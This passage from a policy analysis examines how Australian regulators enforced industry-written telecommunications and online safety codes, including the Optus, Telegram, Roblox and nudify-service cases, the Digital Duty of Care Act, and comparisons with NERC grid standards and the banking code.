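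In July 2023 ACMA announced that eight companies had broken the code's rules on customers who were struggling to pay. It directed five of them, including Vodafone and SpinTel, to comply, and only warned Optus, Belong and MyRepublic (ACMA, *Eight telcos breach consumer protection rules*, 2023). Optus had faced several earlier actions, though not necessarily over the same rules.

ACMA says that it generally uses the minimum power needed to get a result. This makes companies more willing to report their own breaches. In July 2021 Optus told ACMA that it had not properly checked or reported the broadband speeds its customers could get, and had charged some of them wrongly. ACMA found more than 34,000 breaches. It ordered Optus to hire an auditor and offer remedies to the customers, but did not fine it. Lee and colleagues thought a fine would arguably have discouraged other companies from reporting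 their own mistakes. The remedial direction also benefited the customers, whereas a fine would have gone to the government.

The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 12, 2025-26* describes documents that the ABC obtained under freedom of information law. They showed that ACMA had agreed to reduce a fine for Optus over public safety breaches and had sent the company a draft media release to check. ACCAN called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry. ACMA replied that the law requires it to let companies comment on reports that could harm their interests, and that it changes media releases only to correct facts. This reply answers the complaint about the media release better than the complaint about the fine.

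The record from 2010 to 2023 fits the bottom of the enforcement pyramid but not the top. Of the 309 companies, 230 faced only one action, which is what the theory predicts if most companies reform when a regulator speaks to them. The same pattern would appear if ACMA rarely went back to check. Enforcement did not escalate far against the 79 companies that faced more than one action, since only three cases ended in a court penalty. ACMA also had no power to shut a company out of the market, the sanction at the top of the pyramid, however often the company broke the rules.

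### The yearly compliance statements

The industry also checked compliance itself. From 2012 the consumer code required each provider to send Communications Compliance a yearly statement, called an attestation. Providers assessed themselves, and Communications Compliance judged whether their documents were convincing.

The attestation requirement mainly caught providers that didn't submit their documents. Lee and colleagues found that nearly half of the enforcement actions (240 of 502) concerned this duty. The 95 warnings in 2013 came from an audit soon after the system began. iTnews' *Eleven telcos in ACMA's sights for breaching consumer protection rules* reported that ACMA again directed companies, ten of them, to lodge their statements in 2019.

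Counting the attestations therefore makes ACMA look more active on companies' treatment of customers than it was. Without them, it took about 19 actions a year, across more than a thousand providers. Another 73 of the 502 concerned the number database. Only 49 were about complaint handling, and 35 were about advertising or the information companies gave customers.

Paperwork breaches matter a little, because a provider that ignores a simple form may be ignoring harder rules too. Australia also had no public register of providers, so the forms gave the regulator some idea of who was selling phone and internet services. But a provider that knowingly mistreats its customers has a strong incentive to complete the form properly.

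After ACMA decided to replace the consumer code, Communications Compliance announced that it would not collect statements in 2026 and would shut down, according to CommCom's *CSP Registration*. It also told providers to keep following the code until the new standard replaces it.

### The Optus sales case

The largest penalty over the way an Australian phone company sold its services was the A$100 million that Optus had to pay in 2025. Its sales staff had pressed vulnerable customers to take phones and contracts that they did not want or could not afford. The competition regulator, the ACCC, brought the court case under general consumer law, so the penalty did not come from ACMA or the code.

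The case was about unconscionable conduct, roughly behaviour so unfair that it offends good conscience. The consumer code had rules on responsible selling and on checking whether customers could pay, so it was supposed to prevent much of this conduct. The ACCC could not have used the code, because only ACMA enforces it.

ACMA could have acted separately, but under the two-step route Optus would have paid no penalty for sales that had already happened. Even after a direction, the maximum penalty was A$250,000 per breach, so ACMA would have needed to prove at least 400 new breaches to reach A$100 million.

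Consumer law also has a drawback, because it is much harder to prove that a sale was unconscionable than to prove that a company skipped a credit check. Breaches of the code were easier to prove, but consumer law carried the large penalties. A regulator that could seek penalties that large under the code could have acted on smaller breaches, before the conduct became bad enough for a A$100 million case.

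The Fair Call Coalition (2025) cited the Optus penalty and a A$50 million penalty against Telstra as reasons for ACMA, rather than the industry, to write the rules on selling. The penalties are stronger evidence for tougher sanctions than for changing who writes the rules. If the industry's code had carried penalties of that size from the first breach, Optus would have had a strong reason to obey it.

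### The Bill to remove the first step

The government responded with the Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025. An earlier version lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2025 election. The House of Representatives passed the second version on 14 May 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval, so ACMA could not yet use any of the new powers.

Under the Bill, companies must comply with every registered code, and a court can penalise the first breach. The maximum penalty for breaking a code or an industry standard rises from A$250,000 to the greatest of:

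- 30,300 penalty units, which was A$9.999 million when the government introduced the Bill;
- three times what the company gained from the breach;
- 30% of the company's turnover during the breach, if the court cannot work out the gain.

A company that made A$20 million from bad sales could therefore face a penalty of up to A$60 million. If the court could not work out how much the company gained and its sales over the period were A$500 million, the maximum would be A$150 million.

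Infringement notices matter more day to day, because ACMA uses them far more often than it goes to court. Until now, a notice for breaking a standard, or for disobeying a direction to follow a code, has been limited to 60 penalty units, or A$19,800 per breach at the 2025 value. Mallesons' *CSP registrations and higher penalties* (2025) points out that the Bill does not itself raise this limit but lets the minister raise it to as much as 20% of the maximum court penalty, or about A$2 million. The Bill lowers the ceiling for some statutory rules, for which the minister could already allow notices of up to A$5.94 million.

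The Bill's other large change is a public register of providers. A company would have to be on it to sell phone or internet services to the public, and network owners could not supply unregistered companies. ACMA could refuse or cancel a registration if, for example, a provider posed a significant risk to consumers, which would add the top sanction missing from its enforcement pyramid, the power to exclude a provider from the market.

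The industry supported the Bill overall but doubted that rogue providers were common. Communications Alliance thought small companies more often broke rules because they did not know about all of them. The hundreds of actions over missing attestations are fairly consistent with that explanation, but also with companies knowing about the form and ignoring it. A register would help in either case, since ACMA could at least write to everyone on it.

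Direct enforcement of codes and the higher penalties begin the day after the Bill receives royal assent. The register may start as late as 12 months after assent, and companies then have six months to join.

A Senate committee objected that direct enforcement would also apply to breaches from before the Bill became law, so a company could face a penalty for conduct that had risked only a warning or direction at the time. The government replied that it expected ACMA to take "a common-sense approach". The higher maximum penalties apply only to later conduct, so an old breach would presumably carry the old limit of A$250,000.

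By the time the Bill passed the House, ACMA had already decided to replace the consumer code with a standard, which would be directly enforceable even without the Bill. The Bill still matters for that standard because otherwise the maximum penalty for a breach would remain A$250,000. Direct enforcement would make the most difference to the remaining codes, such as those on the number database and scam calls.

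### Did companies change?

Complaints to the ombudsman fell after the industry rewrote its consumer code in 2012. A March 2014 ACMA audit of 46 providers also supports Communications Alliance's claim that companies complied well with the rule on plan summaries. It found that 90% complied immediately and 2% had no summary.

But complaints rose again later in the decade, as households moved to the national broadband network, even though the code was still in force. If the code caused the first fall, it should have prevented at least some of this rise.

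It is even harder to credit the 2019 code with reducing complaints. Complaints to the ombudsman had dropped below 60,000 a year by March 2026, but ACMA had introduced several rules of its own in 2018, including a standard on handling complaints and others on the move to the broadband network, which had been a major source of trouble. Any of these rules, or the end of the move, could explain a fall after 2019. Prices also fell by more than 20% after 2016, according to the industry's figures in Information Age, and customers who pay less may complain less.

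ACMA also counts the complaints that companies receive directly. There were 182,292 in October to December 2025, 14.4% fewer than a year earlier, but the share that went on to the ombudsman rose.

| Quarter | Complaints to companies | Share reaching the ombudsman | Implied complaints to the ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 206,223 | 6.2% | about 12,800 |
| October–December 2025 | 182,292 | 7.3% | about 13,300 |

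Complaints to companies fell by 12% in six months, while the number reaching the ombudsman hardly changed. Companies may have resolved the easy problems and left the hard ones, or they may have recorded fewer complaints. The second explanation is plausible because companies decide for themselves what to count as a complaint. In early 2026 ACMA held 26 meetings with providers about how they applied its definitions. It also warned the internet provider Skymesh for breaking the complaint record-keeping rules 20 times between 2022 and 2024. In one quarter of 2025, 93.2% of Skymesh's complaints went to the ombudsman.

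These percentages are not very reliable. ACMA gave the share for July to September 2025 as 6.5% in one quarterly report and implied 6.9% in the next. The share had fallen back to 6.6% by April to June 2026, according to ACMA's complaints data.

Complaint numbers also leave out people who never complain. Consumer advocates cited research in which 22% of customers felt pressured to buy a more expensive contract than they wanted. Most of those people probably never contacted the ombudsman, and some may not have known they could.

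The scam calls code, which ACMA registered in December 2020, requires phone companies to detect, trace and block scam calls. It later came to cover scam texts too. Even critics of the consumer code would leave technical cooperation like blocking to industry, and Information Age credited the industry with technical progress in it. But the number of blocked calls is a poor measure of success, because it rises both when companies get better at blocking and when criminals make more calls. Money lost to scams would be a better measure, though banks and police also affect it.

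Commsrisk, a trade website, reported on five companies that breached the scam code. All five received directions to comply with it and with the number database code. ACMA called these directions the strongest enforcement outcome available to it. None of the five paid a fine, so a company that had let scam messages through in breach of the code kept the money it saved by not blocking them.

The rules on financial hardship are the best test of whether companies behave differently when a regulator writes the rules, because the subject moved from the industry's code to an ACMA standard in March 2024. The ombudsman then studied 900 hardship complaints from the standard's first year. ACCAN's *Ombudsman report finds telcos must do more for vulnerable consumers* (2025) described the findings as "a clear picture of non-compliance" and said companies sometimes made customers' problems worse. Because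 the ombudsman hears only from people whose company has let them down, the study cannot show how common the failures were or whether they were becoming rarer. It does show that companies kept breaking the rules after a regulator had written them and a first breach could bring a financial penalty.

ACMA has also been gentle in enforcing its newest standard, on domestic and family violence. In 2025 it checked 50 companies' websites for the required information and initially found just under half non-compliant. It sent 17 companies letters with a deadline to fix the problem, though it could have issued infringement notices because this was a standard and not a code. A letter may be the quickest way to correct a web page, and the rule had only just taken effect. Companies will judge how seriously to take the standard by how ACMA treats those that miss the deadline.

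## How Australia's online safety codes were enforced

eSafety has much larger penalties behind its codes than ACMA does. A company that disobeys a direction to follow an online code can face a penalty of about A$50 million, roughly 200 times the A$250,000 that a phone company risks for the same thing. Yet eSafety has taken few public actions. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* covers the cases in which it considers that a company has broken a code or standard, and on 20 November 2026 there were seven, the oldest from August 2025. ACMA averaged about 37 actions a year between 2010 and 2023, although nearly half of those were about missing paperwork.

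### The seven actions

All seven concern one of two groups of services. The first is messaging, gaming and dating services, whose rules the table calls the messaging standard and the messaging code. The second is websites, apps, file storage and many AI tools, whose rules it calls the websites standard and the websites code. eSafety's standards cover the worst material, and the industry's codes aim to keep children away from age-restricted material.

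| Date | Service | Rule | What eSafety objected to | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | OmeTV, a video chat service | Messaging standard | Safety features and settings; dealing with eSafety and passing on unresolved complaints | Unclear |
| 2 September 2025 | Unnamed | Websites standard | Deterring child sexual exploitation material; telling Australian users about eSafety | Unclear |
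| 19 May 2026 | Unnamed "nudify" service | Websites code | No age checks before people make or view pornography | Direction to comply issued |
| 16 June 2026 | Unnamed | Websites code | The same two clauses as in May | Unclear |
| 29 July 2026 | Telegram | Messaging standard | Seven failures, mostly over pro-terror material | Before the Federal Court |
| 19 August 2026 | Roblox | Messaging standard | Adults' contact with under-16s; private accounts; reporting tools | Enforceable undertaking |
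| 6 November 2026 | Unnamed | Messaging code | No risk assessments; no risk profile given to eSafety when it asked | Unclear |

Four of the actions were based on standards and three on codes. The only court case and the only enforceable undertaking were both based on a standard.

The November breach is more serious than a phone company's missing compliance statement because, under these codes, a service's risk profile helps determine what it has to do. A service that never assesses its risks may be skipping every duty that depends on that assessment.

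eSafety withheld the names of four services on public safety grounds, including all three under the codes. That makes sense for an obscure website, which might gain visitors from the publicity. But it also spares the company any embarrassment, and it stops outsiders from checking whether the service changed.

### Telegram

eSafety spent a year investigating the messaging service Telegram and then took its provider to the Federal Court in July 2026. Most of the case is about videos of terrorist violence. According to eSafety, Australian users reported publicly posted material, including videos of terrorist executions, and some of it stayed up for as long as three weeks. eSafety also alleges that Telegram failed to shut down the accounts, channels and groups responsible, and did not tell people what had happened to their complaints.

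Other allegations concern videos that Telegram should have found without any reports, including the livestream of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and footage of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York. Such material had been on Telegram for nearly three months before it came down. Both attacks are notorious, so comparing uploads with a database of known terrorist videos should have caught many copies, though edited versions can be harder to match.

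Telegram reports more than a billion users worldwide, and Australians visit it about 1.5 million times a month. Its groups can hold up to 200,000 people, and its broadcast channels have no audience limit.

Some of the allegations will be much easier to prove than others. A judge can check whether Telegram's terms of service banned pro-terror material on every part of the service. Judging whether Telegram removed a video "as soon as practicable" or handled a report in an "appropriate and timely" way is harder. The court may have to decide how quickly a service with a billion users should be able to act on one report.

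eSafety is asking the court to find that Telegram contravened section 146(1) of the Online Safety Act. The court decides how many contraventions there were, and if it counted one for each of the seven failures on eSafety's list, the ceiling would be:

7 × A$54.6 million = A$382.2 million

The court could order far less, and it has not yet found that Telegram did anything wrong. On 20 November eSafety reported only that the case was before the court, so the case has not yet produced evidence that Telegram has changed.

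Three of the seven allegations involve duties that were weaker in the industry's rejected draft for messaging services: enforcing the service's own rules, finding known pro-terror material and disrupting its spread. Much of Telegram's alleged conduct would probably still have breached the draft, because it required the largest high-risk services to detect known pro-terror material, and Telegram is very large.

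By writing the rule itself, eSafety mainly gained the power to sue without first issuing a direction. Under an industry code, Telegram could have removed the videos after receiving a direction and paid no penalty for the months they were online.

### Roblox

Roblox is a platform where people play and build games, and about 1.7 million Australian children use it. eSafety had discussed child safety with the company for two years before accepting the undertaking in August 2026. Those talks led Roblox to announce new safety measures in 2025.

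eSafety tested the platform early in 2026 and found several gaps:

- Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent.
- Children and adults could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including interests and account name, and the child had no way to hide it.

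eSafety did not say whether Roblox had broken its 2025 promises or had never promised to fix these things. Either would be a reason to doubt voluntary measures, because outsiders learned about the gaps only when a regulator went looking.

Roblox maintained that it was already meeting its legal obligations, but it agreed to further changes. It committed to stopping adults from contacting children they don't know unless a parent consents, strengthening the settings that make children's accounts private by default, and telling users what happened to their reports. It must also hire an independent auditor to judge whether its safety measures work, including its age-estimation technology. eSafety said this was the first outside audit required under the Online Safety Act.

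The auditor is the biggest improvement on the measures Roblox announced in 2025, which relied on the company to check itself or on eSafety to find time to run tests.

Through the undertaking, eSafety got changes within months without having to prove a breach in court. Roblox avoided a finding against it and paid no penalty for the period in which strangers could contact children. If Roblox breaks the undertaking, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order it to comply and make any other order the court thinks appropriate. This remedy is weaker than an automatic fine, but the standard still applies to Roblox.

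Roblox had three months to make the changes, until about 19 November 2026. The company stayed in Australia and agreed to change, but the audit will probably be needed to show how much it did.

The Roblox case follows the enforcement pyramid more closely than most of ACMA's record does. eSafety started with persuasion, checked the results, and escalated when they fell short. Roblox could also see that court action was a real possibility, because eSafety had sued Telegram under the same standard three weeks earlier.

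### The nudify service

A nudify service uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake sexual image. In May 2026, eSafety acted against one of the most popular of these services in Australia, run by a provider based in Argentina. The service's Australian traffic had risen sharply over half a year, to nearly 40,000 visits a month by March (eSafety, 2026).

The website code on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March. eSafety contacted the provider soon afterwards and got no reply, so on 19 May it directed the provider to comply within 14 days. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* found that the provider had broken two clauses by having no age checks for people generating pornography with AI or for people viewing it.

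The two-step route was quick here. eSafety issued a formal direction ten weeks after the code began, and it could have sought a penalty of up to A$49.5 million soon after the 14-day deadline passed. By contrast, Lycamobile received its first fine under a telecommunications code 17 months after ACMA found a breach. The two-step route works better when the regulator sets short deadlines and the final penalty is large.

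But a large penalty is less of a threat to a company with no obvious assets in Australia. eSafety also said it could order search engines to stop listing the site. That threat may have been more credible, because Google and Microsoft are much easier to reach than a provider that doesn't answer letters.

It is unclear whether this provider added age checks, withdrew from Australia or ignored the direction. On 16 June, two weeks after the deadline, eSafety recorded another action under the same two clauses against an unnamed service. This could be the same company, but it was more likely a different one, because a company that had ignored the direction would have breached the direction as well as the code.

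Three other nudify services did withdraw from Australia after eSafety took action in late 2025. People had used them to make sexual images of schoolchildren. The services have since returned under a new owner with compulsory age checks. This is the clearest change of behaviour in eSafety's record so far, and it continued after they returned. The unnamed action of September 2025 was probably part of this case, since it concerned child sexual exploitation material on the same kind of service.

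The change was also limited, at least as eSafety has described it. Age checks keep children from using a nudify service, but an adult can still upload a photograph of a colleague or a former partner. Inman Grant said the code required these companies "at the very least" to keep children out, and that it was hard to see any good use for such services. In September 2025 the government had announced it would ban them.

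Inman Grant also reminded companies that the industry had drafted the codes itself. Large companies with lawyers in Sydney negotiated the text, but eSafety has so far enforced it against services too obscure or too dangerous to name. An Argentine provider that doesn't answer the regulator presumably had no part in the drafting, so the argument that companies follow rules they helped write has little to do with these cases.

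### Why the strongest actions came under the standards

The rules have been in force for very different lengths of time, so the count of seven may not mean that eSafety is tougher on breaches of its own rules.

| Rules | In force since | Months to 20 November 2026 | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety's two standards | December 2024 | 23 | 4 |
| The messaging and websites codes | March 2026 | 8 | 3 |
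| The 13 codes for other services | December 2023 for the oldest | Up to 35 | 0 |

For the same two groups of services, eSafety has acted at about twice the rate under the codes as under the standards. It took three actions in eight months under the codes, or about one every 11 weeks, and four in 23 months under the standards, or one every 25 weeks. With numbers this small, one more case either way would change the comparison a lot, but the figures don't suggest that eSafety is reluctant to use codes written by industry.

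Another reason no case under the codes has reached court is that enforcement takes a long time. The Telegram investigation lasted a year, and the talks with Roblox lasted two. An investigation of similar length that began on the day the new codes took effect would still be running.

The two-step route would have kept the Telegram case out of court at this stage, however long a code had been in force. It is less closely connected to the Roblox case, because eSafety can accept an undertaking over a code as well, but a company negotiates differently when the regulator can already sue it.

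The 13 other codes have led to no listed actions. Time in force cannot explain this, because five of them, covering social networks, app stores, internet access, hosting and equipment, have been binding since December 2023, a year longer than the standards.

The kind of service probably explains some of this. A few very large companies run the main social networks and app stores, and they have compliance staff and reputations to protect. The messaging and websites groups range from giants such as Telegram to thousands of small services, some of which were built to make or share harmful images. The industry's first drafts for these groups were also too weak, which may not be a coincidence, because the hardest rules to agree on were for private files and private messages.

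The other companies may also have obeyed their codes. eSafety's published list doesn't show whether they did, because it covers only cases in which eSafety believes there was a breach. It doesn't show how many companies eSafety checked and cleared, or how many fixed a problem after a phone call. Roblox did not appear on the list before August 2026, even though eSafety had been pressing the company for two years. A social network could be in the same position now.

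The record does not prove that industry codes cannot be enforced. The best test would be a service that ignores a direction under a code, and one of the unnamed services may already be doing so. If eSafety took such a service to court and won a large penalty, the two-step route would look like a short delay. If a series of directions had no effect, the route would look more like the telecommunications record.

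### The Digital Duty of Care Act

There may be little time left to see how the online codes work in practice, because on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which replaces them with a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The vote was 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. The government has no Senate majority and needed the Greens, a minor party, who obtained a much higher maximum penalty, according to ABC News.

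The government had proposed a maximum of A$109 million. The final figure is 5% of a company's global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above:

A$109 million ÷ 5% = A$2.18 billion

A platform with a turnover of A$300 billion could face a penalty of up to A$15 billion, about 275 times the most that eSafety can seek for one breach of a standard. For a small service like the one in Argentina, the maximum roughly doubles, and a penalty would still be hard to collect.

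The Act also lets users sue platforms, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Under the codes and standards, enforcement has depended on how many cases eSafety has the staff and the will to pursue. Users could sue companies that eSafety leaves alone, though they would have to pay for a lawyer and convince a court that the platform was to blame.

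### What happens to the codes

The codes have about a year left. The government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), proposed repealing all of Part 9, Division 7 of the Online Safety Act, which contains the procedure for codes and standards. The repeal and the new duty were to start on the same day, once 12 months had passed after royal assent. Parliament amended the Bill after September, but Reuters reported that the final Act also replaces the codes and takes effect in a year.

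The Act therefore abolishes eSafety's own standards along with the industry's codes. If the final version follows the draft that Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) described, it also removes the government's non-binding Basic Online Safety Expectations. eSafety used these expectations in April 2026 to make Roblox and other gaming companies report on how they protect children.

The codes on age-restricted material will be in force only briefly. The messaging code took effect 20 months after eSafety asked for it and will apply for about 21 months before the repeal.

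Online companies had asked for at least 12 months in which obeying the codes would count as obeying the duty. The September draft gave them the 12 months but not that protection. The codes would apply until the duty replaced them, and the draft's transitional provisions carried over some existing authorisations, agreements and guidelines but no codes. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* had described a plan to incorporate the existing codes and standards into the duty during the transitional year. Some of their content, such as the requirement to look for known child abuse images in cloud storage, may therefore return as guidance or government rules.

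The repeal is unlikely to end the Telegram case. Under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, repealing an Australian law does not normally cancel liability for breaches committed while it was in force, or stop a court case about them. But the court could easily rule after the standard is repealed. Its reading of "as soon as practicable" would then mainly be a guide to what counts as a reasonable step under the duty.

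The independent review that proposed the duty of care reported in 2024, before the standards took effect and before any of the seven actions, so weaknesses in eSafety's enforcement record did not cause the repeal. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) says the review found that the framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online.

### Enforcing the duty

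Several powers in the September draft address problems eSafety had in its first cases. For example, to deal with providers that don't reply, eSafety could require a company to name a contact who lives in Australia, and a notice given to that person would count as given to the company. Ignoring the requirement would carry a penalty of up to 1,000 penalty units, or A$1.82 million for a corporation at the current unit value.

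Nudify services get a power of their own. If eSafety had reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed mainly to make fake nude images, or that people mainly used it for that, it could order app stores and search engines to remove the app, the links and any advertising. They would have 24 hours, and the maximum penalty for a corporation that refused would be A$10.9 million:

6,000 units × 5 × A$364 = A$10.92 million

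This puts the duty on companies that do business in Australia, which avoids the difficulty of punishing a provider in Argentina. It also covers adult victims, whom the code's age checks do not protect. Under the draft, the power would start the day after royal assent and the duty a year later.

eSafety's investigators could also use false identities, which the draft calls "sock puppets". They could open accounts, test features and ask an AI tool to generate material, as long as doing so was not itself a crime. They could interact with real users only as far as necessary to keep the account open. That would put tests like those on Roblox, and tests of chatbots and image generators, on a clear legal footing. Jenny Duxbury of DIGI told Reuters that the false accounts, along with access to information about people's use of online services, raised "serious privacy issues".

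University researchers could also use false identities, and the government could require companies to give them data. If that works, outsiders could begin to find out whether the services eSafety has never acted against are obeying the rules, which eSafety's list doesn't show.

The duty is harder to apply than the rules it replaces. Those rules depended on simple facts, such as whether Telegram's terms of service banned pro-terror material everywhere, or that the nudify provider had no age checks. Under the duty, eSafety must persuade a court that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which depends on what the company knew, what it could have done and how much that would have cost. The Optus sales case involved the same trade-off between large penalties and breaches that are easy to prove.

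Duxbury called the law "too vague", and some of its categories are broad. One covers material that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", and another covers material that "glorifies crime". A court could take years to decide whether a rap song or a heated political argument falls into either category.

The government responded that high penalties would apply only to "egregious or systemic" breaches, Biometric Update reported in June. That is reassuring for companies, but it brings back something like the first step of the two-step route. A company that breaches the duty once may still get a warning and a chance to fix the problem. The law guaranteed that chance under the codes, but from late 2027 eSafety will decide whether to give it.

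## What happened when other industries' own rules became binding

Australia's phone and online companies wrote their codes knowing that a regulator could enforce them, so their record isn't evidence of what happens when a voluntary code becomes enforceable by penalties. American electricity companies' voluntary standards became enforceable in this way in 2007. Australian banks have been able to make their code enforceable since 2020 but have not done so. Under a different arrangement, companies that run American websites for children get some protection from the regulator if they join an approved industry programme.

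### The rules for America's power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for running the high-voltage grid. The electricity industry set it up in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern states, and for almost 40 years companies followed its rules voluntarily.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while the local utility's alarm system was down. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A US-Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first rules became binding in June 2007.

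NERC still writes the text. Drafting teams, mostly people from electricity companies, prepare a standard, which then needs two-thirds support in a weighted vote of the industry and other groups, such as large customers and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable and in the public interest, or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject or to change part of an existing one, but it can't write the text itself.

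FERC used these powers immediately. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but ordered improvements to 56 of the 83. The approved standards could take effect while NERC worked on the changes. eSafety, by contrast, had to refuse the whole websites code because of its file storage clauses.

NERC's first cybersecurity standards are a good test of whether rules are written more weakly when they will be binding, because companies already knew the standards would carry penalties when NERC adopted them in 2006. The drafters told companies to apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment", and in places let a company accept a risk instead of dealing with it. Companies could have used either provision to excuse a great deal. FERC approved the standards in January 2008 but ordered NERC to remove both provisions, and the version FERC approved in September 2009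 no longer included them.

The industry can also work quickly when FERC sets a deadline. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. FERC again objected to some wording, this time "widespread", which might have let companies leave out some critical substations.

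### How NERC's rules are enforced

Six regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which NERC approves and FERC can review. FERC's staff also run their own cybersecurity audits. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* reports that most of the procedures they checked in fiscal 2025 met the standards, but that they found possible violations and security risks.

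Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 breaches in 2025, while the most frequently broken standard on grid operations and planning accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). These counts depend heavily on companies reporting their own breaches. *Oversight Trends Update*, from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, lists the strength of companies' internal controls among the factors that affect how often they report. A company that checks itself carefully may therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

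Most breaches do not lead to a fine. McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights* gives NERC's figures for cases published between October 2022 and September 2023. NERC treated 888 breaches as "compliance exceptions", which cover minor problems, and put another 173 through a programme called "find, fix, track". Either way, the company has to fix the problem but pays no penalty. Staff from NERC and FERC reviewed 62 of these 1,061 cases, about 6%, to check how the regional bodies had handled them.

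That is about twice the number of actions that ACMA made public in thirteen and a half years. The record also looks more like the enforcement pyramid, because serious breaches have led to large penalties. The legal maximum was US$1 million per violation per day in 2005 and has since risen with inflation to more than US$1.5 million. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off protective equipment while looking for a fault, and a large part of the state lost power. The company agreed to a US$25 million settlement the following year, including US$5 million for making its grid more reliable.

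In 2019 another utility, which NERC did not name, agreed to pay US$10 million for 127 breaches of the cybersecurity standards, an average of about US$79,000 each. Smaller settlements are more typical. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reported that Georgia Power would pay US$175,000.

These penalties show that a regulator can strictly enforce rules written by industry. The industry wrote every standard these companies broke, and a company could face a penalty for its first breach.

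### Fewer blackouts?

It is harder to tell whether mandatory rules have made the grid more reliable. The United States had no cascading blackout as large as the 2003 one in the following two decades, but this is weak evidence because the previous one in the north-east had been 38 years earlier. Ordinary power cuts are not much help either, since most start on local lines that NERC's standards don't cover.

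The history of cold-weather rules for power plants shows what can happen when precautions stay voluntary. After a freeze shut down Texas power plants in 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended ways to protect plants from the cold. NERC published guidance but did not start drafting mandatory rules until after another cold spell in 2018. In February 2021, before those rules were ready, a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the rules that August.

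The delay suggests that binding rules can leave large gaps when the industry controls what gets drafted. FERC shares the blame because it could have ordered a cold-weather standard in 2011, as it did for physical security in 2014. FERC has since asked for better evidence of how quickly NERC works. NERC (2025) agreed to track the time from identifying a risk to acting on it, and the share of ballots that win approval.

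### The penalties that Australian banks declined

Australia's banking code dates from 1993, and the Australian Banking Association, which represents the banks, owns and writes it. The code is part of each customer's contract, so a customer can take a breach to the financial complaints authority or to court. The financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), approves the code but does not monitor or enforce it (ASIC, 2024).

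In 2019, after exposing serious misconduct in the banks, an Australian royal commission led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne recommended giving legal force to parts of industry codes. Since 17 December 2020, the regulator ASIC has been able to seek a penalty in court when a company breaks an "enforceable code provision". A clause qualifies only if the industry proposes it and agrees to it, and if breaking it is likely to cause a customer significant and direct harm.

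No industry had done so five years later. ASIC's *Codes of conduct for the financial services and credit sectors* (2025) records that no approved code contained an enforceable provision. The industry's reluctance is striking because the maximum penalty is only 300 penalty units:

300 units × A$364 = A$109,200

An online company risks up to 500 times as much for breaching one of eSafety's standards.

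The best chance to attach penalties to the banking code came in 2021, when Mike Callaghan independently reviewed it. He identified two candidates, the banks' existing promise to treat customers in a "fair, reasonable and ethical manner" and a new promise to take all reasonable steps to have proper systems for complying with the code. The association rejected both.

The banks had argued against such penalties since before the law passed. In *Enforceability of Codes* (2019), the Australian Banking Association said that if a rule was important enough to carry a penalty, Parliament should make it. In its *ASIC Consultation Paper 373* (2024), the association added that the promise about compliance systems was too vague to enforce and overlapped with existing rules, so a bank could be penalised twice for the same conduct. It also asked why ASIC should penalise conduct that Parliament had chosen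 not to.

Each of these points is reasonable, but together they leave the banks almost nothing to propose. A clause that repeats the law could penalise a bank twice, and a clause that goes further than the law could punish something Parliament chose to leave alone. A code is supposed to go further than the law, so the objection about going too far could apply to any of its most useful clauses.

Consumer groups concluded that the system was "dead on arrival", according to Consumer Action Law Centre's *Consumer advocates welcome revised Banking Code of Practice with incremental improvements noted*. When ASIC consulted on its guidance in 2025, one respondent wanted ASIC to insist on enforceable clauses where customers could suffer the most harm. ASIC (2025) replied that it could not, because both sides have to agree.

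### Did the threat of penalties weaken the banking code?

The association changed the clause that Callaghan had picked out, replacing "fair, reasonable and ethical" with "efficiently, honestly and fairly", the standard that banks already had to meet under their licences. ASIC's *Proposed changes to the Banking Code of Practice* (2023) then noted that making the clause enforceable was no longer an issue.

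This is the clearest case here of an industry weakening a promise because it might become binding, but Callaghan had given the banks that option. He recommended a penalty only if they did not match the wording to the law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *ASIC approves ABA's revised Banking Code* (2024) explained the change as a way to avoid having two slightly different standards. That is a sensible aim, but the banks achieved it by giving up the stricter standard.

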